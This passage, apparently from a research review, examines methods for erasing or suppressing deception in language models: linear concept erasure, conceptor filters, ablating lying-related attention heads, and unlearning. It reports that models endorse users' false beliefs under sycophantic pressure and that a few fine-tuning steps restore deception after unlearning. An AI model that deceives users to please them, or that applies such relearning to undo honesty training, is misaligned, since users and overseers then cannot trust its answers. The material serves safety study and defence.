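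Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

Each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together. The best linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹(2, 0), which is the direction (2, −1). It subtracts some of the second coordinate, even though the averages don't differ there, because this cancels some of the noise in the first.

INLP would remove (2, −1). The only direction left is the perpendicular one, (1, 2)/√5, and the gap between the averages along it is

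(2, 0)·(1, 2)/√5 = 2/√5 ≈ 0.89.

A second classifier can use this gap. With equally large groups and normally distributed noise, the best possible accuracy falls from about 88% to 65%, which is still above the 50% expected by chance. A second round would close the gap, but only by deleting everything else in the activation. Removing (1, 0) instead closes the gap in one step and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. LEACE keeps slightly more of the activation. It would move (3, 2) to (2.5, 2), because a high second coordinate predicts a somewhat high first coordinate whether or not the concept is present.

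Real data show the same pattern. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. One projection along the difference of means removed the linear information about gender that INLP took 10 to 15 rounds to remove. Adding random projections reproduced INLP's other effects, which suggests that many of INLP's later rounds had little to do with gender. Neither method removed non-linear information about gender. A non-linear classifier still identified gender 81.6% of the time after the single projection and 85.0% after INLP.

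Belrose and colleagues found an even larger mismatch for part of speech in BERT, an older language model. With 18 categories, LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. The layer where erasure did the most damage, which suggests where BERT uses part of speech, also depended on the method. It was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE, well after the layers where probes predict part of speech best.

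The figure of nearly 100 rounds for deception therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model. Larger models also tend to have longer activation vectors, which give each new classifier more ways to separate the same examples, so the number of rounds could grow with model size for that reason alone.

Being able to erase deception by removing one direction doesn't show that deception is one-dimensional. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a method which always succeeds by removing one direction can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one. They studied whether models represent an answer as factually correct. After linear erasure, probes in five models fell to AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.51.

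Cho and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions differently, by swapping a few learned coordinates between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer and checking whether the predicted correctness switched too. This worked best with one to five coordinates, depending on the model. A similar experiment on deception would be much more informative than counting INLP rounds, but it would still need reliable labels, which are harder to get for deception than for correctness.

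### Whether making a trait unreadable changes what a model writes

Most erasure studies of abstract traits stop once a probe can no longer detect the trait, without testing whether the behaviour changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for instance, followed up their steering experiments by removing the directions for one kind of sycophancy and testing whether probes could still detect the others. They found the same separation between the behaviours in models up to Llama 3.3 70B. This supports dividing sycophancy into separate behaviours, but doesn't show whether the models became less sycophantic.

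Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, give a good reason not to assume that they did. A conceptor is a soft filter fitted to the directions along which activations vary most when a trait is present. Its complement shrinks those directions, which is why researchers use it to suppress traits. The full operation is

*h*′ = *m* + β(*I* − *C*)(*h* − *m*),

where *m* is the average activation with the trait, *C* is the conceptor, *I* leaves an activation unchanged, and β rescales the result. If the filter shrinks a deviation from the average to 0.9 of its size and β is 2, the deviation ends up 1.8 times as large as it began.

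The researchers found this kind of expansion when they fitted filters meant to suppress seven traits, including sycophancy, in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With settings taken from earlier work, all 21 filters enlarged deviations in every direction by a factor of at least 1.66.

An operation that expands activations could still suppress a trait in the text, so Razdan and Balamurugan also ran each operation without the filter, keeping the average and β the same. They compared 480 pairs of responses across four of the traits. The filter changed the wording of 285 responses, but the average differences in trait expression ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points on a 100-point scale, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Any suppression could therefore have come from the other parts of the operation. Filters with different settings might do better, since some settings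 shrank certain directions, but the researchers did not generate text with them.

Razdan and Balamurugan also compared the filter with true erasure. The filter is reversible, so a new probe can undo it, and the probe's balanced accuracy stayed at 0.893. Removing one dimension with LEACE lowered it to 0.663, and removing 20 with INLP lowered it to 0.669, whereas removing random dimensions had almost no effect. LEACE probably left accuracy above chance (0.5) because its guarantee applies to the data used to fit the eraser. It makes the class averages equal on that data, but with only 120 training examples, the averages for new examples will still differ slightly. They generated no text after erasure, so these results also concern only what a probe can read.

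### Removing parts of a model

Refusal is the best-known case in which one direction appeared to control a whole behaviour in a language model. Nobody seems to have published a test that erases a deception direction from a large model with LEACE or INLP and then counts how often the model deceives. The closest experiments remove something other than a deception direction.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, switched off attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when asked normally and incorrectly when told to lie, and searched for the heads whose removal most reduced lying. Switching off 12 of the 1,024 heads made wrong answers about as rare as when the model was not told to lie. In one example, when told to make something up about Jeff Bezos, the original model described him as a cook from New Orleans,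 but with 20 heads switched off it described him as the founder of Amazon.

This is a clear change in behaviour, but as with honesty steering, the intervention may weaken the effect of the instruction to lie rather than the model's ability to deceive. Huan and colleagues found that the model combines the subject of the question with words such as "lie" at the tokens just before its reply. Blocking attention to those words also disrupted the lie. They report that switching off the heads also reduces deception in longer conversations. A stronger test would give the model an incentive to deceive without mentioning lies.

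Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tested whether deception returns after removal. The experiment used DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million parameters, and sparse autoencoders trained on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4. Each cycle removed up to 50 features associated with the false statements, then retrained the model on false statements alone. The "deception score" fell after every removal and recovered during every retraining, with no lasting decline over ten cycles. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

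Kapelko concludes that deception is spread across the network and entangled with general language ability. However, a feature unrelated to deception can also score highly, because the score divides a feature's *highest* activation on false statements by its *average* activation on true ones. For example, a feature that activates at 10 on 1% of both true and false statements, and is otherwise inactive, would score about 10/0.1 = 100. The score also measures behaviour only indirectly, because it is calculated from activations rather than from a count of false answers.

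The cause of the language damage is also unclear. Perplexity rose mainly during retraining, and repeated training on a small set of false statements could harm a model even with no features removed. Kapelko notes that a comparison with random features would have strengthened the evidence.

DistilGPT-2 is also far too small to tell us much about strategic deception. In this experiment, deception meant producing a false statement when the prompt required one. Nothing suggests that the model had a goal or represented what a reader would believe. The result shows at most that a small network can relearn a type of text when trained on more of it. Even so, an eraser fitted to one version of a model may not suit the next. When Kapelko kept removing the features identified in the first cycle, perplexity jumped to as much as 120 after one round of retraining.

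### What retraining removes from larger models

The best evidence on larger models comes from changing their weights. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a DeepSeek-R1 model. In most of their examples, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) makes pleasing the user the goal, and the user then states a false belief. Tang and Khanna kept only cases where the model answered the bare question correctly but endorsed the false belief under pressure.

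Training the models to give their neutral answers even under pressure nearly eliminated the deception, but the models also began to ignore their system prompts in general. The researchers' own method, PACT, adds a short passage to the reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides to answer on the merits. It also trains on harmless system prompts, such as requests to keep a secret.

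| Measure | Model | Before training | Neutral answers | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | QwQ | 66.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Deceptive answers | DeepSeek-R1 | 50.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | QwQ | 27 | 2 | 28 |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | DeepSeek-R1 | 28 | 2 | 25 |
| System instructions followed | QwQ | 94.2% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| System instructions followed | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 54.8% | 81.4% |

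Scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed with either method, so standard ability tests would not have detected the loss of secrets and instructions. An erasure study that used only those tests could miss similar damage.

PACT suppressed deception without removing the capacity for it. When Tang and Khanna gave the retrained models ten further training steps on deceptive answers, deception rose from 2.9% to 59.3% in QwQ and from 6.8% to 78.6% in DeepSeek-R1. These rates come from an automatic count of endorsed false claims, which is slightly less strict than the measure used in the table. Ten examples about questions the models had not seen in training worked about as well. The same small amount of training was much less effective at teaching the original models to give in on questions where they had previously held firm, so the retrained models were evidently recovering a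 capacity they still had.

Tests of the models' activations, run on the simpler method, suggest this happened because the model still detected the pressure and the training had added an opposing shift in its late layers, which a few more training steps could cancel. However, deception did not return by itself in the versions tested, and it remained rare after 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions. That may be good enough for a developer who controls the weights, but it is much less reassuring for a model whose weights anyone can download. In image models, deliberate attempts often recovered erased content.

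Removing the capacity completely might not be desirable anyway, because a model that could not represent deception would probably struggle to recognise a scam, write a convincing villain or keep a surprise party secret. A more useful goal is a model that understands deception, doesn't practise it and is hard to retrain to deceive. Tang and Khanna tried to get closer to this by simulating the relearning attack during training with the simpler method. Ten steps of the real attack then raised deception only to 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in DeepSeek-R1, but 25 steps were enough to defeat the protection in QwQ. The protected models also almost stopped mentioning the user in their reasoning. Tang and Khanna have not yet reported whether adding the same protection to PACT would avoid this side effect.
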